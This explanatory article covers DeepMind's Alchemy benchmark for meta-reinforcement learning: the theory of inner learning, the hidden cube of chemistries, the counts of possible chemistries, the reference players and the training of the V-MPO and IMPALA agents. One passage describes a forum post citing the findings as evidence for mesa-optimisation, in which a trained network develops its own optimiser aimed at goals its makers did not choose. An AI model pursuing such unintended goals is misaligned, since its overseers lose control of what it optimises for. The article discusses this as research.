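# DeepMind's Alchemy benchmark and why reinforcement-learning agents failed to infer its hidden causal rules

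## Learning within an episode, and why the task must be hidden

Alchemy is a computer game that DeepMind released in 2021 as a benchmark for meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on many related tasks so that it learns each new one faster. The player applies potions to stones to make the stones more valuable. The potions' effects change with every play, so the player has to discover them by experiment. In *Alchemy*, Wang, King and colleagues (2021) trained two strong agents on millions of plays. Both scored about as well as a simple hand-written policy that applies potions at random. They studied one of the agents closely and found that its own moves had revealed the rules it needed, but it failed to use them.

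Theory at the time gave reasons to expect that an agent with memory, trained for reward on tasks whose rules it could not see, would learn to work out those rules as it played. That expectation rests partly on a solid argument and partly on an assumption about training, and Alchemy bears on the assumption.

### Reinforcement learning with a memory

In reinforcement learning, an agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is the agent's policy. In deep reinforcement learning, the policy is a neural network, and training adjusts the strengths of the network's connections, called weights, so that actions which led to more reward become more likely. This takes a lot of experience. *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016) reports that mastering one Atari game took nearly 40 days of uninterrupted play, whereas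 a human tester had needed two hours.

A network can also have a memory. At each step a recurrent network takes in a new input *x*ₜ together with its own previous internal state *s*ₜ₋₁, and computes two things:

- an output, *y*ₜ = *f*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₋₁), which sets the action;
- a new internal state, *s*ₜ = *g*(*x*ₜ, *s*ₜ₋₁), which it carries to the next step.

The LSTM is a common recurrent design. A transformer gets a similar effect by looking back over stored past inputs. In both, fixed weights determine how the network uses its inputs and memory, but the contents of memory change from step to step, so the same network can act differently after different experiences.

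Meta-reinforcement learning, or meta-RL, uses this. At the start of each episode, the environment draws a new task and the trainers wipe the network's memory. The agent works on that task until the episode ends, and with each observation it also receives its last action and the reward that followed. An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights to raise the total reward over the episode. After many thousands of episodes, the researchers freeze the weights and give the agent tasks it has never seen. If it still improves during an episode, the improvement must come from its memory, and this is called inner learning.

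*Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) demonstrated learning within an episode on about the simplest problem there is, the two-armed bandit. The agent has 100 pulls to collect as much reward as it can from two levers, each of which gives a reward with its own unknown probability. These probabilities change every episode. After 20,000 training episodes, the researchers set the learning rate to zero and ran 300 new ones. The network lost less reward to bad pulls than Thompson sampling and UCB, two standard algorithms designed for bandits, though it did not quite match the Gittins index, a method that gives the best possible play on average. The plotted results come from the best five of 100 hyperparameter settings, so they show what the method can reach more than what it typically reaches. When the researchers removed the reward from the network's inputs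 and changed nothing else, performance fell to chance, because the agent had been learning from those rewards.

The way a network learns within an episode can differ considerably from the algorithm that trained it. In a paper on the prefrontal cortex, Wang, Kurth-Nelson and Botvinick (2018) trained a network with a learning rate of 0.00005 on bandits whose payoffs were sometimes stable and sometimes volatile. With its weights frozen, the network adjusted its choices at rates thousands of times larger than that, and it adjusted faster in volatile periods, as human players do. They also trained a network on bandits in which the two payoff probabilities always summed to one, so that a bad left lever implied a good right one. That network found the better lever sooner than a network trained on levers with unrelated payoffs. Training had stored the regularity shared by all episodes in the weights,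 so the network only had to use its memory to work out which case the current episode was.

### The formal setting

The Alchemy paper states the general problem in the language of partially observable Markov decision processes, the standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. Such a process consists of:

- a set of states *S*, a set of actions *A* and a set of possible observations Ω;
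- a transition function *T*, which gives the next state after an action;
- a reward function *R*;
- an observation function *O*, which fixes what the agent perceives of the current state.

Wang and colleagues add to these a set of parameters Θ that govern *T*, *R* and *O*. The environment draws Θ from a fixed probability distribution, the prior, at the start of each episode and keeps it until the episode ends. In Alchemy, Θ is the episode's chemistry, which determines what the stones can look like, what they are worth, and what each potion does to them.

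The agent must learn two things at different speeds. Its weights can encode the structure of the prior over many episodes because the prior never changes, but only its memory can track the particular Θ, which changes every episode. The authors describe this as hierarchical Bayesian inference, in which a slow process infers how tasks vary in general and a fast one infers which task is present now. *Where Do Human Heuristics Come From?* (2019) similarly says that meta-RL can be viewed as an ordinary algorithm applied to a partially observable problem in which the hidden information is the identity of the task.

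What the training tries to maximise is the expected total reward, averaged over the prior:

J(π) = E over Θ of E[ *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … + *r*ₙ | Θ, π ]

Here π is the policy and *n* is the number of steps in an episode. J has no term for learning, so any learning that emerges does so because it raises J.

### When learning pays

Whether learning within an episode raises J depends on what the agent can see. Suppose that every observation includes a label that identifies Θ, along with everything else about the agent's present situation. The best action then depends only on the label and the situation. Even if earlier events in the episode were full of clues about Θ, a policy that learned from them would score no higher than one that read the label, so reward does not favour learning from them.

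Without the label, the agent starts with only the prior, and each result it sees makes some values of Θ more probable and others less. Bayes' rule gives the exact update, in which a value's new probability is proportional to its old probability multiplied by the chance of the observed result if that value were the true one. Together, these probabilities make up the agent's belief state.

An agent with a memory can always ignore what it remembers, so its best policy never does worse than the best policy that ignores history. It does strictly better if some experience the agent can actually have would change which action is best. Duan and colleagues similarly state that as long as different tasks call for different strategies, the agent has to act on its belief about which task it is in. In a theoretical review of meta-learning, Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019) make the same point about prediction,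 where hiding which source produces the data forces the learner to rely on past data.

In a small example, an episode has two trials. In each trial, the player gets a new stone and applies either a red or a green potion. Red earns 10 points and green earns 0 in half of all episodes, and the rewards are reversed in the other half.

When the label is visible, a card on the table names the good potion. The player reads it and earns 10 points in each of the two trials, 20 in all, so having a memory would not raise the score.

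A player who can't see the label and has no memory picks red with some probability *p*. The expected score for a trial is ½ × 10*p* + ½ × 10(1 − *p*), which is 5 whatever *p* is, so the expected score for two trials is 10 points.

*Label hidden, with memory.* The first trial is still a guess, worth 5 points on average, but the agent can tell from the result which color is good for the rest of the episode. If red earned 0, for example, green is good. The agent can then earn the full 10 points on the second trial, for an average of 15 per episode.

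Remembering the result of one test is therefore worth 5 points when the label is hidden and nothing when it is visible. The gap grows in longer episodes because the agent can use that result in every later trial.

| | Two trials | Ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Label visible, with or without memory | 20 | 100 |
| Label hidden, no memory | 10 | 50 |
| Label hidden, remembers the first test | 15 | 95 |

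Finding out the hidden rules loses the agent the last 5 points, between 95 and 100, and no policy can avoid this loss. The two versions of the game can use the same potions, rewards and network, and differ only in the card.

The parameters must be hidden, and they must also affect which action is best. Suppose both potions earn 10 in some episodes and both earn 4 in others. The player cannot see which kind of episode it is in, and one test would reveal it, but the result would not help it choose because the two potions always earn the same amount.

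The argument is also limited to incentives. Reward on tasks with a visible label would not select for a habit of experimenting, but an agent that had picked up the habit on other tasks might keep experimenting even when the label is visible.

### The claim that learning emerges by itself

Inner learning would be useful in the cases described above, but a bolder claim is that it will appear whenever a few general conditions are met. The two 2016 papers lean towards this claim. Duan and colleagues write that their set-up forces the agent to integrate all the information it has received and to keep adapting its strategy. Wang and colleagues are more cautious, writing that the network comes to implement its own learning algorithm "when the approach is successful".

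In 2018, Wang and colleagues proposed that dopamine, the brain's reward signal, trains the prefrontal cortex to become a second, faster learning system. They named three premises: a recurrent network, weights that a reward-driven algorithm adjusts, and an environment that poses a series of related tasks. They wrote, without the earlier hedge, that these three together are "sufficient" to produce a form of meta-learning. Their evidence was six simulations of neuroscience experiments, on the scale of bandit problems, with a deliberately simple network.

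The claim reached a wider audience in 2020 through *Matt Botvinick on the spontaneous emergence of learning*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Botvinick led neuroscience research at DeepMind and co-authored the 2016 and 2018 papers and the Alchemy paper. In the interview summarised in the post, he described starting with one learning algorithm and seeing another emerge "out of thin air". The post reduces the conditions for this to a system with memory, weights trained by reinforcement learning, and a sequence of similar inputs. It presents the result as tentative evidence for mesa-optimisation, the worry that a trained network may develop an optimisation process of its own, possibly towards goals its makers did not choose.

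The three conditions, as worded there, are too weak. The two-potion game with the card on the table satisfies all of them, but its reward doesn't encourage inner learning. This objection applies slightly less to the 2018 paper, which adds that its environment requires "ongoing inference" from the learner, which in effect means that something relevant is hidden.

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection in the comments, calling the finding extremely basic theory. In a bandit problem, he argued, the agent does not know which lever is best, so any good policy has to depend on what has happened so far, and nobody should be surprised that training produced such a policy. It mattered little to him whether this was called "learning" or "conditioning on observations". Another commenter doubted that the networks need to do anything sophisticated. A crude rule might solve such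 a task, such as picking whichever option has given the best rewards over the last ten steps nine times in ten, and otherwise picking at random. The two-potion game supports this doubt, because "repeat after a 10, switch after a 0" is a perfect policy and needs only one bit of memory. A third participant replied by citing work suggesting that these networks track the quantities a Bayesian reasoner would need, which would mean they do more than repeat recently successful choices.

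Shah's objection is sound for bandits, but it also assumes that training on a problem yields something close to the best policy for that problem. That assumption failed in Alchemy, where, as in bandits, the best policy must depend on history. The agents had memories, reward, a huge family of related tasks and a hidden parameter that mattered for nearly every move. These conditions are stronger than either the 2018 paper or the post requires.

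### What "in the limit" leaves open

The theoretical support for the claim comes mostly from Ortega and colleagues. In training, the environment draws tasks from the prior, the agent plays them, and the algorithm raises the average score. That average is a sampled estimate of J, the expected reward under the prior. A policy that maximises J using only its history is, by definition, Bayes-optimal. It weighs the reward a test gives up against the value of what the test may reveal, as well as any policy could with the same information. An agent that fully optimises the training objective is therefore Bayes-optimal, without anyone having to program in Bayes' rule.

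Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues (2020), in *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents*, checked this on 14 problems for which they could compute the optimum. In ten of them, a network predicts the next observation in a random sequence, and the other four are two-armed bandits. Each episode lasted 20 steps. They trained LSTMs ten times on each problem. The trained networks behaved almost exactly like the optimal agents, and runs that differed early in training converged on the same behaviour.

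They then fitted a map from the network's internal states to those of the Bayes-optimal agent, and another in the opposite direction, to test whether each could reproduce the other's outputs. The Bayes-optimal agent reproduced the network's outputs well, but the reverse was less reliable, probably because the network stores more than it needs. To predict coin flips, for example, a Bayes-optimal agent needs only the counts of heads and tails, so heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads leave it in the same state, but the network may represent the two sequences differently. These results are good evidence that training alone can form something like a belief state in memory, but they come from problems in which the belief state is tiny. For a two-lever bandit where each pull is either rewarded or not, four running counts are enough.

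The theorem assumes that training reaches the optimum, which Ortega and colleagues themselves consider a very strong assumption. Mikulik and colleagues split it into two conditions, that the network can represent the optimal policy and that training converges to it. They warn that either may fail in more complex tasks.

Duan and colleagues had already found a case that distinguishes these failures. On a bandit with 50 levers and 500 pulls, their network trained by reinforcement learning scored 438.9 on average, against 463.7 for the Gittins index and 249.6 for random pulling. That closed about 88 per cent of the gap between random pulling and Gittins. When they trained the same network design to imitate recorded Gittins play, without reward, it matched the Gittins index. The network could therefore represent the better policy, but reinforcement learning had not found it. With only ten pulls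 on the same 50 levers, the reward-trained network slightly beat their Gittins approximation, 6.8 to 6.5, so the shortfall appeared on the longer problem.

How a reward-driven search can stall is easy to show in the two-potion game with the label hidden. Give the player a third choice: leave the stone alone and collect a safe 6 points. A player without memory should always take it, for 12 points over two trials, since a random potion is worth only 5. Testing a potion and then using the result still earns 15. Now consider a half-trained network that tests in the first trial with probability *e*. After a test it makes correct use of the result with probability *u*, and otherwise it falls back on the safe 6. Its expected score is

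12 + *e*(4*u* − 1)

Testing raises the score only if *u* is above one quarter. Below that, it lowers the score, so training that follows the score will reduce *e*. Once *e* is near zero, changes in *u* barely affect the score, so the network gets almost no signal for learning to use a test. It settles at 12 points even though a 15-point policy is available, and more training of the same kind may not change that.

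This example shows that small improvements can fail to reach an optimal policy, even one well within the network's capacity, when two behaviors have to develop together before either increases reward. Alchemy's agents did not have exactly this problem, since they used potions freely and saw plenty of results.

When Wang and colleagues introduced Alchemy, they cited the result that such methods can implement Bayes-optimal policies "in the limit of training". This result does not specify how many episodes of training are needed. One of the two agents they tested, IMPALA, is named after the training algorithm that Mikulik and colleagues had used a year earlier to reach near-perfect play on bandits. That earlier paper had left open what kind of suboptimal policy a network would learn when a task was too complex for the theory's conditions to hold.

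## How Alchemy works

An episode of Alchemy has ten trials of sixty seconds each. The player faces a table with a cauldron, three stones and twelve potions. The stones vary in size, colour and shape, and each has a marker whose brightness shows the stone's current value: −3, −1, +1 or +15 points. The potions come in six colours: red, green, yellow, orange, pink and turquoise.

Touching a stone to a potion uses up the potion and may change the stone's appearance and value. The player earns a stone's value by dropping it into the cauldron, and the stone then leaves the game. Stones still on the table when the minute is up earn nothing, so the player always scores higher by leaving a stone worth −3 or −1 on the table than by putting it into the cauldron.

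Each trial has new stones and potions, in new positions and under new lighting, but the chemistry stays the same for all ten trials of an episode. The player gets 30 stones and 120 potions over the episode. The game then draws a new chemistry for the next one.

The markers show the player what each stone on the table is worth, but the player has to find out what each potion will do and what a stone would be worth if it looked different.

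The main version is a first-person 3D video game built in the Unity game engine. The agent receives a colour image of 96 by 72 pixels, along with signals about the position and force of its hand and whether it is holding anything. It can walk, move its hand and grab. A trial lasts 1,800 frames. DeepMind's agents held each action for four frames, so they made 450 decisions per trial and 4,500 per episode.

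### What the designers wanted

Research on meta-RL had what Wang and colleagues call a "problem problem", a shortage of good tasks to train and test on. They wanted a family of tasks that was accessible, meaning that researchers know exactly how the tasks are generated and can work out how well a perfect learner would do. They also wanted the tasks to be interesting, with parts that combine, causes to discover, general concepts that carry over from task to task, and actions that have to come in the right order.

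DeepMind's researchers argued that earlier benchmarks were either accessible or rich, but not both. Bandits are accessible because a few payoff probabilities describe the whole task, but they offer little to discover. Collections of Atari games are far richer, but nobody can write down the distribution they come from. Researchers therefore cannot be sure that practice on some of the games should help with the others, and they cannot calculate the best possible score.

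Alchemy has many more possibilities than a bandit, but a short, published procedure generates all of them. This allowed its designers to write an ideal observer, a hand-built player that tracks exactly which chemistries are still possible.

### The cube behind the stones

Every stone has a hidden position on a cube, called its latent state. Three coordinates describe it, *c* = (*c*₁, *c*₂, *c*₃), and each is either −1 or 1, so there are eight corners. The corner determines the stone's value:

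R(*c*) = 15 if *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃ = 3, and otherwise R(*c*) = *c*₁ + *c*₂ + *c*₃

One corner is therefore worth 15 points, three are worth 1, three are worth −1, and one is worth −3. Each step towards the best corner adds 2 points, except the last, which adds 14. A player who stops one step short has a stone worth 1 point instead of 15.

A potion moves a stone along one edge of the cube. Its effect, *p*, points up or down one of the three axes, which makes six possible effects. The rule for applying it is:

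*c* becomes *c* + 2*p* if the cube has an open edge between those two corners; otherwise *c* stays the same

The factor of 2 is the distance between a coordinate's two possible values, −1 and 1. A potion that raises a coordinate has no effect on a stone where that coordinate is already at its maximum of 1, but the player still loses the potion.

The player sees sizes, shapes and colours, but not a stone's coordinates or the direction of a potion's effect. Two maps connect these visible features to the cube.

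The stone map, S(*c*) = S_rotate S_reflect *c*, converts a corner *c* of the cube into a stone's appearance. The reflection can flip each axis or leave it unchanged, giving 2³ = 8 possibilities. It determines, for example, whether large or small stones are better in this episode. The rotation has four equally likely settings. One leaves the cube unchanged, and the other three turn it by 45 degrees around one of the axes and then shrink it to fit the feature range.

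With no rotation, each latent coordinate matches one visible feature, and a potion changes one feature at a time. A turn around the third axis mixes the first two coordinates:

(*c*₁, *c*₂) becomes ((*c*₁ − *c*₂)/2, (*c*₁ + *c*₂)/2)

Suppose the first feature is colour and the second is size. A potion that moves a stone from (−1, 1) to (1, 1) on the hidden cube changes its appearance from (−1, 0) to (0, 1), so the colour shifts from one extreme to an in-between shade and the size goes from medium to large. The potion changes only one latent coordinate, but the player sees two features change.

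Each chemistry allows only 8 appearances, but there are 20 across all chemistries. The unrotated cube has 8, and the rotated cubes add 12 more in which one feature has its middle value.

The potion map, P(*p*) = P_reflect P_permute *p*, determines which potion colour has which effect. The permutation assigns the three axes to three colour pairs (red with green, yellow with orange, and pink with turquoise) in one of 6 ways. The reflection then determines which colour in each pair moves a stone up the axis and which moves it down, in one of 8 ways, giving 48 possible maps. If the six colours could be matched to the six effects in any order, there would be 720, so a player who knows the pairs can rule out more than nine tenths of the possibilities.

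**Missing edges.** In three quarters of episodes, preconditions close some edges of the cube. Each precondition lets a potion work along one axis only if the stone has a certain value on another. In an unrotated chemistry, for example, the potions that change colour might work only on large stones. The game rejects any set of preconditions that would cut the cube into separate pieces, so with the right potions a stone can always get from any corner to any other.

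### Counting the chemistries

A chemistry is one setting of the open edges, the two parts of the potion map and the two parts of the stone map. Together, these variables make up Θ in the formal model.

Wang and colleagues give the number of possible edge layouts, or graphs, as 109. The precondition rule makes it possible to check that figure:

- With no preconditions there is one graph, the full cube with its 12 edges.
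- One precondition involves a choice of 3 axes to restrict, 2 other axes to depend on and 2 values to require, so there are 12 graphs. Each has two edges missing.
- Two preconditions can combine in 66 ways, but 18 of these split the cube. If the first axis is open only where the second coordinate is 1, for instance, and the second axis only where the first coordinate is 1, then a stone at −1 on both can move along neither. That leaves 48 graphs.
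- Three preconditions leave another 48 connected graphs, each with seven edges. Eight corners need at least seven edges to hold together, so a fourth precondition is impossible.

These add up to 1 + 12 + 48 + 48 = 109. Multiplying by the 6 permutations and 8 reflections of the potion map, and by the 8 reflections and 4 rotations of the stone map, gives the published total:

109 × 6 × 8 × 8 × 4 = 167,424

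Wang and colleagues count about 124 billion possible starting set-ups for a trial, including differences in stones and potions but not in position or lighting.

Some chemistries are more likely than others. The game first picks the number of preconditions, from 0 to 3 with equal probability, and then picks a graph with that many. The full cube therefore appears in a quarter of episodes, while each graph with three preconditions appears in about one episode in 192. In *How to Learn and Represent Abstractions*, AlKhamissi, Srinivasan and colleagues (2021) counted the missing edges in the benchmark's 1,000 evaluation episodes, and their counts fit this scheme.

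| Preconditions | Graphs | Missing edges | Chance per episode | Evaluation episodes, of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | 251 |
| 1 | 12 | 2 | 25% | 278 |
| 2 | 48 | 3 or 4 | 25% | 224 |
| 3 | 48 | 5 | 25% | 247 |

AlKhamissi and colleagues also report that none of these evaluation episodes has a rotated cube. An agent tested on them meets only 41,856 chemistries, a quarter of those possible. These are easier to work out because each potion changes a single feature.

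### The five invariant rules

Wang and colleagues list five regularities that hold in every episode:

1. Stones that look the same have the same value and respond to potions in the same way, and potions of the same colour have the same effects.
2. Only eight stone appearances can occur in an episode. They form the corners of a cube in the space of appearances, and potions move stones only along its edges.
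3. Each potion colour moves stones in one direction only, along parallel edges of the cube.
4. Potion colours come in fixed pairs with opposite effects: red and green, yellow and orange, pink and turquoise.
5. Some edges may be missing, but the pattern of missing edges follows the precondition rule.

A slow learner can store these rules in its weights. The rules don't specify what a green potion does in the current episode, but they greatly reduce the number of potions the agent needs to use to find out. AlKhamissi and colleagues call much the same ideas consistency, parallelism, potion pairs and missing edges.

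### One chemistry worked through

Take a chemistry with no rotation and no missing edges, in which the coordinates stand for the following features:

| Coordinate | At −1 | At 1 | Raised by | Lowered by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *c*₁, colour | purple | blue | green | red |
| *c*₂, size | small | large | yellow | orange |
| *c*₃, shape | round | pointed | turquoise | pink |

The best stone in this episode is large, blue and pointed. Suppose the table holds a small, purple, pointed stone. Its latent state is (−1, −1, 1), which sums to −1, so the stone is worth −1 and its marker shows −1. A green potion moves it to (1, −1, 1), worth 1, and a yellow potion then moves it to (1, 1, 1), worth 15. The player could also use yellow first and reach the same final state through (−1, 1, 1), which is also worth 1.

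If a precondition allows colour to change only when *c*₂ is 1, green and red potions no longer work on small stones. A player who starts with green wastes it, and if that was the only green potion on the table, the stone cannot reach the top in this trial. Starting with yellow still works, because it makes the stone large before the player uses green.

A different precondition makes the puzzle harder. Suppose size can change only when *c*₁ is −1, so yellow and orange potions work only on purple stones. A small, blue, pointed stone at (1, −1, 1) is worth 1 and is next to the best corner, but a yellow potion has no effect on it. Reaching that corner takes three potions. Red turns the stone purple and lowers its value to −1, yellow makes it large and brings its value back to 1, and green turns it blue again, for a value of 15. A player who uses a potion only if it immediately raises the stone's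 value will never find this route.

### What one test reveals

The invariant rules make a single test very informative. For example, a player might have the same small, purple, pointed stone and know the rules but nothing yet about the current chemistry.

The player can rule out most chemistries by looking at the stone, before using any potions. None of the stone's features has a middle value, so the cube is not rotated. The stone's marker shows −1, so exactly one of its three coordinates is 1, which leaves 3 of the 8 reflections. All 48 potion maps and 109 graphs are still possible, so the number of possible chemistries drops from 167,424 to 3 × 48 × 109 = 15,696.

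The player then applies a green potion. The stone turns blue and its marker rises to 1. From this one result the player can conclude several things:

- green always changes purple to blue and never does anything else;
- red always changes blue to purple;
- blue is better than purple on every stone in this episode;
- the other four colours change size and shape.

These facts leave only 8 possible potion maps, 2 reflections, and the 72 of 109 graphs that contain the edge the stone has just crossed, which makes 1,152 combinations. If a yellow potion then makes the stone large and brings its marker to 15, the count drops to 88.

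| What the player has seen | Chemistries still possible |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 167,424 |
| A small, purple, pointed stone worth −1 | 15,696 |
| Green turns it blue, worth 1 | 1,152 |
| Yellow makes it large, worth 15 | 88 |

Among those 88 possibilities, the player still does not know whether turquoise or pink makes stones pointed. It also does not know which of the other edges are missing, and 44 graphs remain possible. The probability of the full cube has risen from 25 per cent to about 42 per cent, because a potion is more likely to work when no edges are missing.

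If the player knew that no edges were missing, one informative test for each colour pair would be enough to work out what all six colours do. A successful first test reduces the 48 possible potion maps to 8, a second reduces them to 2, and a third leaves one. The third test is informative even if the stone does not change, because by then the player knows which feature the potion affects, so no change means that the stone already has the value the potion would give it.

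A failed first test still narrows the possibilities, though less than a successful one. On a full cube, every stone responds to exactly one colour of each pair. If green does nothing to a stone, the player knows that red will work on it, and 24 of the 48 potion maps remain.

A player unaware of the structure needs much longer, because it has to learn the effect of each potion colour on each stone appearance separately, which makes 8 × 6 = 48 combinations. If it saw a green potion turn a small, purple, pointed stone blue, it would learn nothing about green potions on a large, purple, pointed stone, or about red potions on any stone. On a full cube, half of the 48 combinations have no effect, and this player has to find out which ones by wasting potions on them.

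Missing edges make the inference harder because a potion can fail for two reasons. The stone may already be where the potion would take it, or the edge may be missing. Trying the opposite colour on the same stone can distinguish the two, and if both colours fail, the edge is missing.

Knowing the precondition rule helps here too, because edges never go missing one at a time. Suppose the red and green potions change the colour of other stones, but both fail on a small, round one. Then they must fail on all small stones or on all round ones. The player can find out which by testing a small, pointed stone with whichever of the two potions could change its colour. If the stone changes, the potions fail on round stones; otherwise, they fail on small ones.

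### The symbolic version

An agent could do badly at the 3D game for reasons that have little to do with working out chemistries. It might fail to recognise the stones in a small image, or make mistakes in the long series of movements needed to dip a stone into a potion. DeepMind therefore also made a symbolic version, which generates chemistries, stones and potions by the same procedure but removes the images and the movement.

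The agent receives a list of numbers that describes everything on the table. According to *Hands-on Alchemy*, a tutorial from Analytics India Magazine, the list has 39 numbers, with five for each of the three stones, which leaves two for each of the twelve potions. A stone's numbers cover its three visible features, its value and whether it has gone into the cauldron. To act, the agent chooses a stone and either a potion or the cauldron. That makes 3 × 13 = 39 actions, plus a fortieth that does nothing.

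Each trial lasts 20 steps, and the whole episode lasts 200. Using every potion and banking every stone takes 15 steps, so time is no longer a constraint. The agent still has to find out what the potions do, remember it from trial to trial, and plan what order to use them in.

The standard symbolic version also keeps a small difficulty. Its actions refer to potions by their place in a list, and the colours in those places change from trial to trial. AlKhamissi and colleagues point out that the same action may apply a pink potion in one trial and an orange one in another. An agent therefore has to find the pink potions in the list before it can use what it has learned about them.

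Their own variant removes this step. The agent sees how many potions of each colour are left and chooses a colour, and the program picks a potion of that colour. This shortens the observation to 21 numbers and the list of actions to 22. They also cut each trial to 15 steps to speed up training. Both variants have the same hidden chemistry, but their scores measure slightly different skills.

The symbolic version needs less computation than the 3D game, but DeepMind's experiments on it still used a lot. Each V-MPO experiment on the symbolic version took 460 core-hours on Google's TPU chips and 1.4 million on ordinary processors. Each one on the 3D game took 2,500 core-hours on a newer generation of TPUs and 1.7 million on ordinary processors. AlKhamissi and colleagues ran all their experiments on a machine with a single graphics card.

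### Release and upkeep

Matt Botvinick presented the benchmark in an invited talk at a deep reinforcement learning workshop at NeurIPS 2020, a major machine-learning conference. A preprint followed in February 2021, titled *Alchemy: A structured task distribution for meta-reinforcement learning*. Later that year, Wang and colleagues published it in the NeurIPS datasets and benchmarks track under a new title, *Alchemy: A benchmark and analysis toolkit for meta-reinforcement learning agents*, which puts more emphasis on the tools for studying what an agent has learned.

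DeepMind released both versions of the game with the preprint, along with the hand-built reference players, analysis tools, recorded episodes and a version that people can play. The code is on GitHub as *dm_alchemy*, under the open-source Apache 2.0 licence. The 3D game comes as a Docker container, which packages a program with everything it needs to run.

The software index Ecosyste.ms lists the repository as archived, meaning it is read-only on GitHub. As of the index's last check, the repository was about five years old and nobody had changed the code for almost three years, which puts the last change at around 2023. Anyone can still copy and run the code, but fixes for newer systems would have to be published elsewhere.

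Other researchers have built on the symbolic version. AlKhamissi and colleagues released a program that draws the hidden cube for any episode and uses the opacity of each edge and potion to show how sure the ideal observer is about it. AMAGO, a reinforcement-learning library from the University of Texas at Austin, includes a wrapper that converts symbolic Alchemy to Gymnasium, a common format for training environments.

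## How trained agents scored against reference players

Bringing all 30 stones in an episode to top value would earn 450 points, but the available potions often make that impossible, even for a player who knows the chemistry. Wang and colleagues wrote three reference players by hand to compare their agents with: an ideal observer, an oracle and a random heuristic.

### The ideal observer

The ideal observer starts each episode with the prior over all possible chemistries. Potions involve no chance, so each chemistry gives an observed result a probability of either 1 or 0. To apply Bayes' rule after each potion, the observer removes the chemistries inconsistent with the result and rescales the probabilities of the rest to sum to one.

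To choose a move, the program searches through everything it could do. For each pairing of a stone with a potion, it sorts the remaining chemistries by the result they predict. The combined probability of the chemistries that predict a result is the probability of that result, and those same chemistries form the belief state the player would have afterwards. The program then repeats the calculation from each imagined result. If V(*s*, *p*, *b*) is the best expected number of points still to come in the trial, with stones *s*, potions *p* and belief state *b*, then:

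- using a potion is worth the sum, over possible results, of P(result | *b*) × V(*s*′, *p*′, *b*′);
- banking a stone is worth the stone's points plus V(*s*′, *p*, *b*).

A prime (′) marks what is left after the move. V is the value of the best move, and leaving the remaining stones on the table is worth 0.

Suppose one stone is left, worth 1 point, along with one potion of unknown effect, and the player knows that no edges are missing. The potion's six possible effects are equally likely. One of them raises the stone to 15. Two lower it to −1, and the player then leaves it on the table for 0. The other three do nothing, and the player banks the stone for 1. Using the potion is worth

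1/6 × 15 + 2/6 × 0 + 3/6 × 1 = 3

Banking the stone at once is worth 1, so the ideal observer uses the potion. This calculation has only one step, but at the start of a trial the ideal observer has to search long sequences of moves, and the value of each potion includes any information its result would provide for choosing the next one.

The ideal observer's search stops at the end of the current trial. It carries its belief state into later trials, but it never gives up points now for information that would help only later. It would turn down a test that lost half a point in trial 1 and gained two points in trial 2, so it is not strictly the best possible player of a whole episode.

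Wang and colleagues accepted this because planning over the whole episode would take too much computation. Even within one trial, there are 12! × 3¹², or about 250 trillion, ways to use up twelve potions on three stones if each potion counts as distinct. Potions of the same colour are interchangeable, which makes the real search much smaller, but planning across trials would also have to average over all the stones and potions that might appear next. The team also found that one trial usually leaves only a few possible chemistries, so they expected little benefit from planning further ahead.

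### The oracle and the random heuristic

The oracle uses the same kind of search but receives the full chemistry at the start, so it knows each potion's result and doesn't have to average over possibilities. In the example above, it would use the last potion only if that would raise the stone's value, and would otherwise bank the stone for 1 point. That earns an average of 1/6 × 15 + 5/6 × 1, or about 3.33 points, a third of a point more than the ideal observer.

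The random heuristic needs neither memory nor any knowledge of potions. It picks a stone at random and applies random potions until the stone's marker shows 15, then banks it and moves on to another. When the potions run out, it banks any stone that is worth 1. (Read literally, the published pseudocode picks a new stone before every move, although the accompanying description has the player stay with one stone.)

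In the last-potion example, this player also earns 3 points on average, because using the potion happens to be the right move. Over a full trial, random potions are a slow way to improve stones. When no edges are missing, half of them do nothing and the rest move the stone to a random neighbouring corner. Let *h*₁, *h*₂ and *h*₃ be the average number of random potions it takes to bring a stone to the top from one, two and three steps away. Each actual move takes two potions on average, so

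*h*₁ = 2 + ⅔*h*₂

*h*₂ = 2 + ⅔*h*₁ + ⅓*h*₃

*h*₃ = 2 + *h*₂

If no transformations are blocked, a player who picks potions at random needs an average of 14, 18 or 20 potions to bring a stone to its highest value from one, two or three steps away. Each trial has only 12 potions for all three stones. Some stones reach their highest value sooner by luck, but the player will often run out of potions first.

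### How DeepMind trained the agents

The first agent is named after its training algorithm, V-MPO, which makes successful actions more likely while limiting how much the policy can change in one update. Its memory is a gated Transformer-XL, a transformer adapted for long sequences and stable reinforcement learning. The transformer has six layers and eight attention heads. It receives the symbolic game's list of numbers directly, while images from the 3D game first pass through a separate image network.

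The second agent, IMPALA, has an LSTM memory of 256 units. The researchers tuned it with population-based training, which runs several copies with different settings and replaces the weaker ones with altered versions of the stronger ones. They cleared its memory between episodes but not between trials, so the set-up allowed it to carry knowledge of the chemistry from one trial to the next. They tested IMPALA only on the 3D game, where each experiment used 560 core-hours on TPU chips, less than a quarter of what V-MPO used there.

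Neither agent scored above zero in the 3D game when trained from scratch. Wang and colleagues therefore first trained agents on a simpler version that had one fixed chemistry and gave extra reward for each potion used. They then used kickstarting, in which a new network learns from reward but is also penalized when its action probabilities differ from those of a trained teacher. For V-MPO, they removed the penalty after 500 million steps, a small part of the run.

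The researchers first trained the 3D agents on a fixed chemistry, which does not require learning within an episode, so these agents began the full task with habits that did not involve inference. They trained the symbolic agents from scratch on changing chemistries.

Wang and colleagues report training agents for 2 × 10¹⁰ steps, or 4.44 million episodes. These figures agree for the 3D game, where an episode has 4,500 decisions. For the symbolic game they report 10⁹ episodes, but at 200 steps per episode that would be 2 × 10¹¹ steps, ten times the stated total. The stated total would give 10⁸ episodes. The captions to the training curves suggest a third figure of about 10⁷ episodes, based on 1,000 points of 2 million steps each. Even this lowest figure is about 60 episodes for every possible chemistry, so the symbolic agents had plenty of practice.

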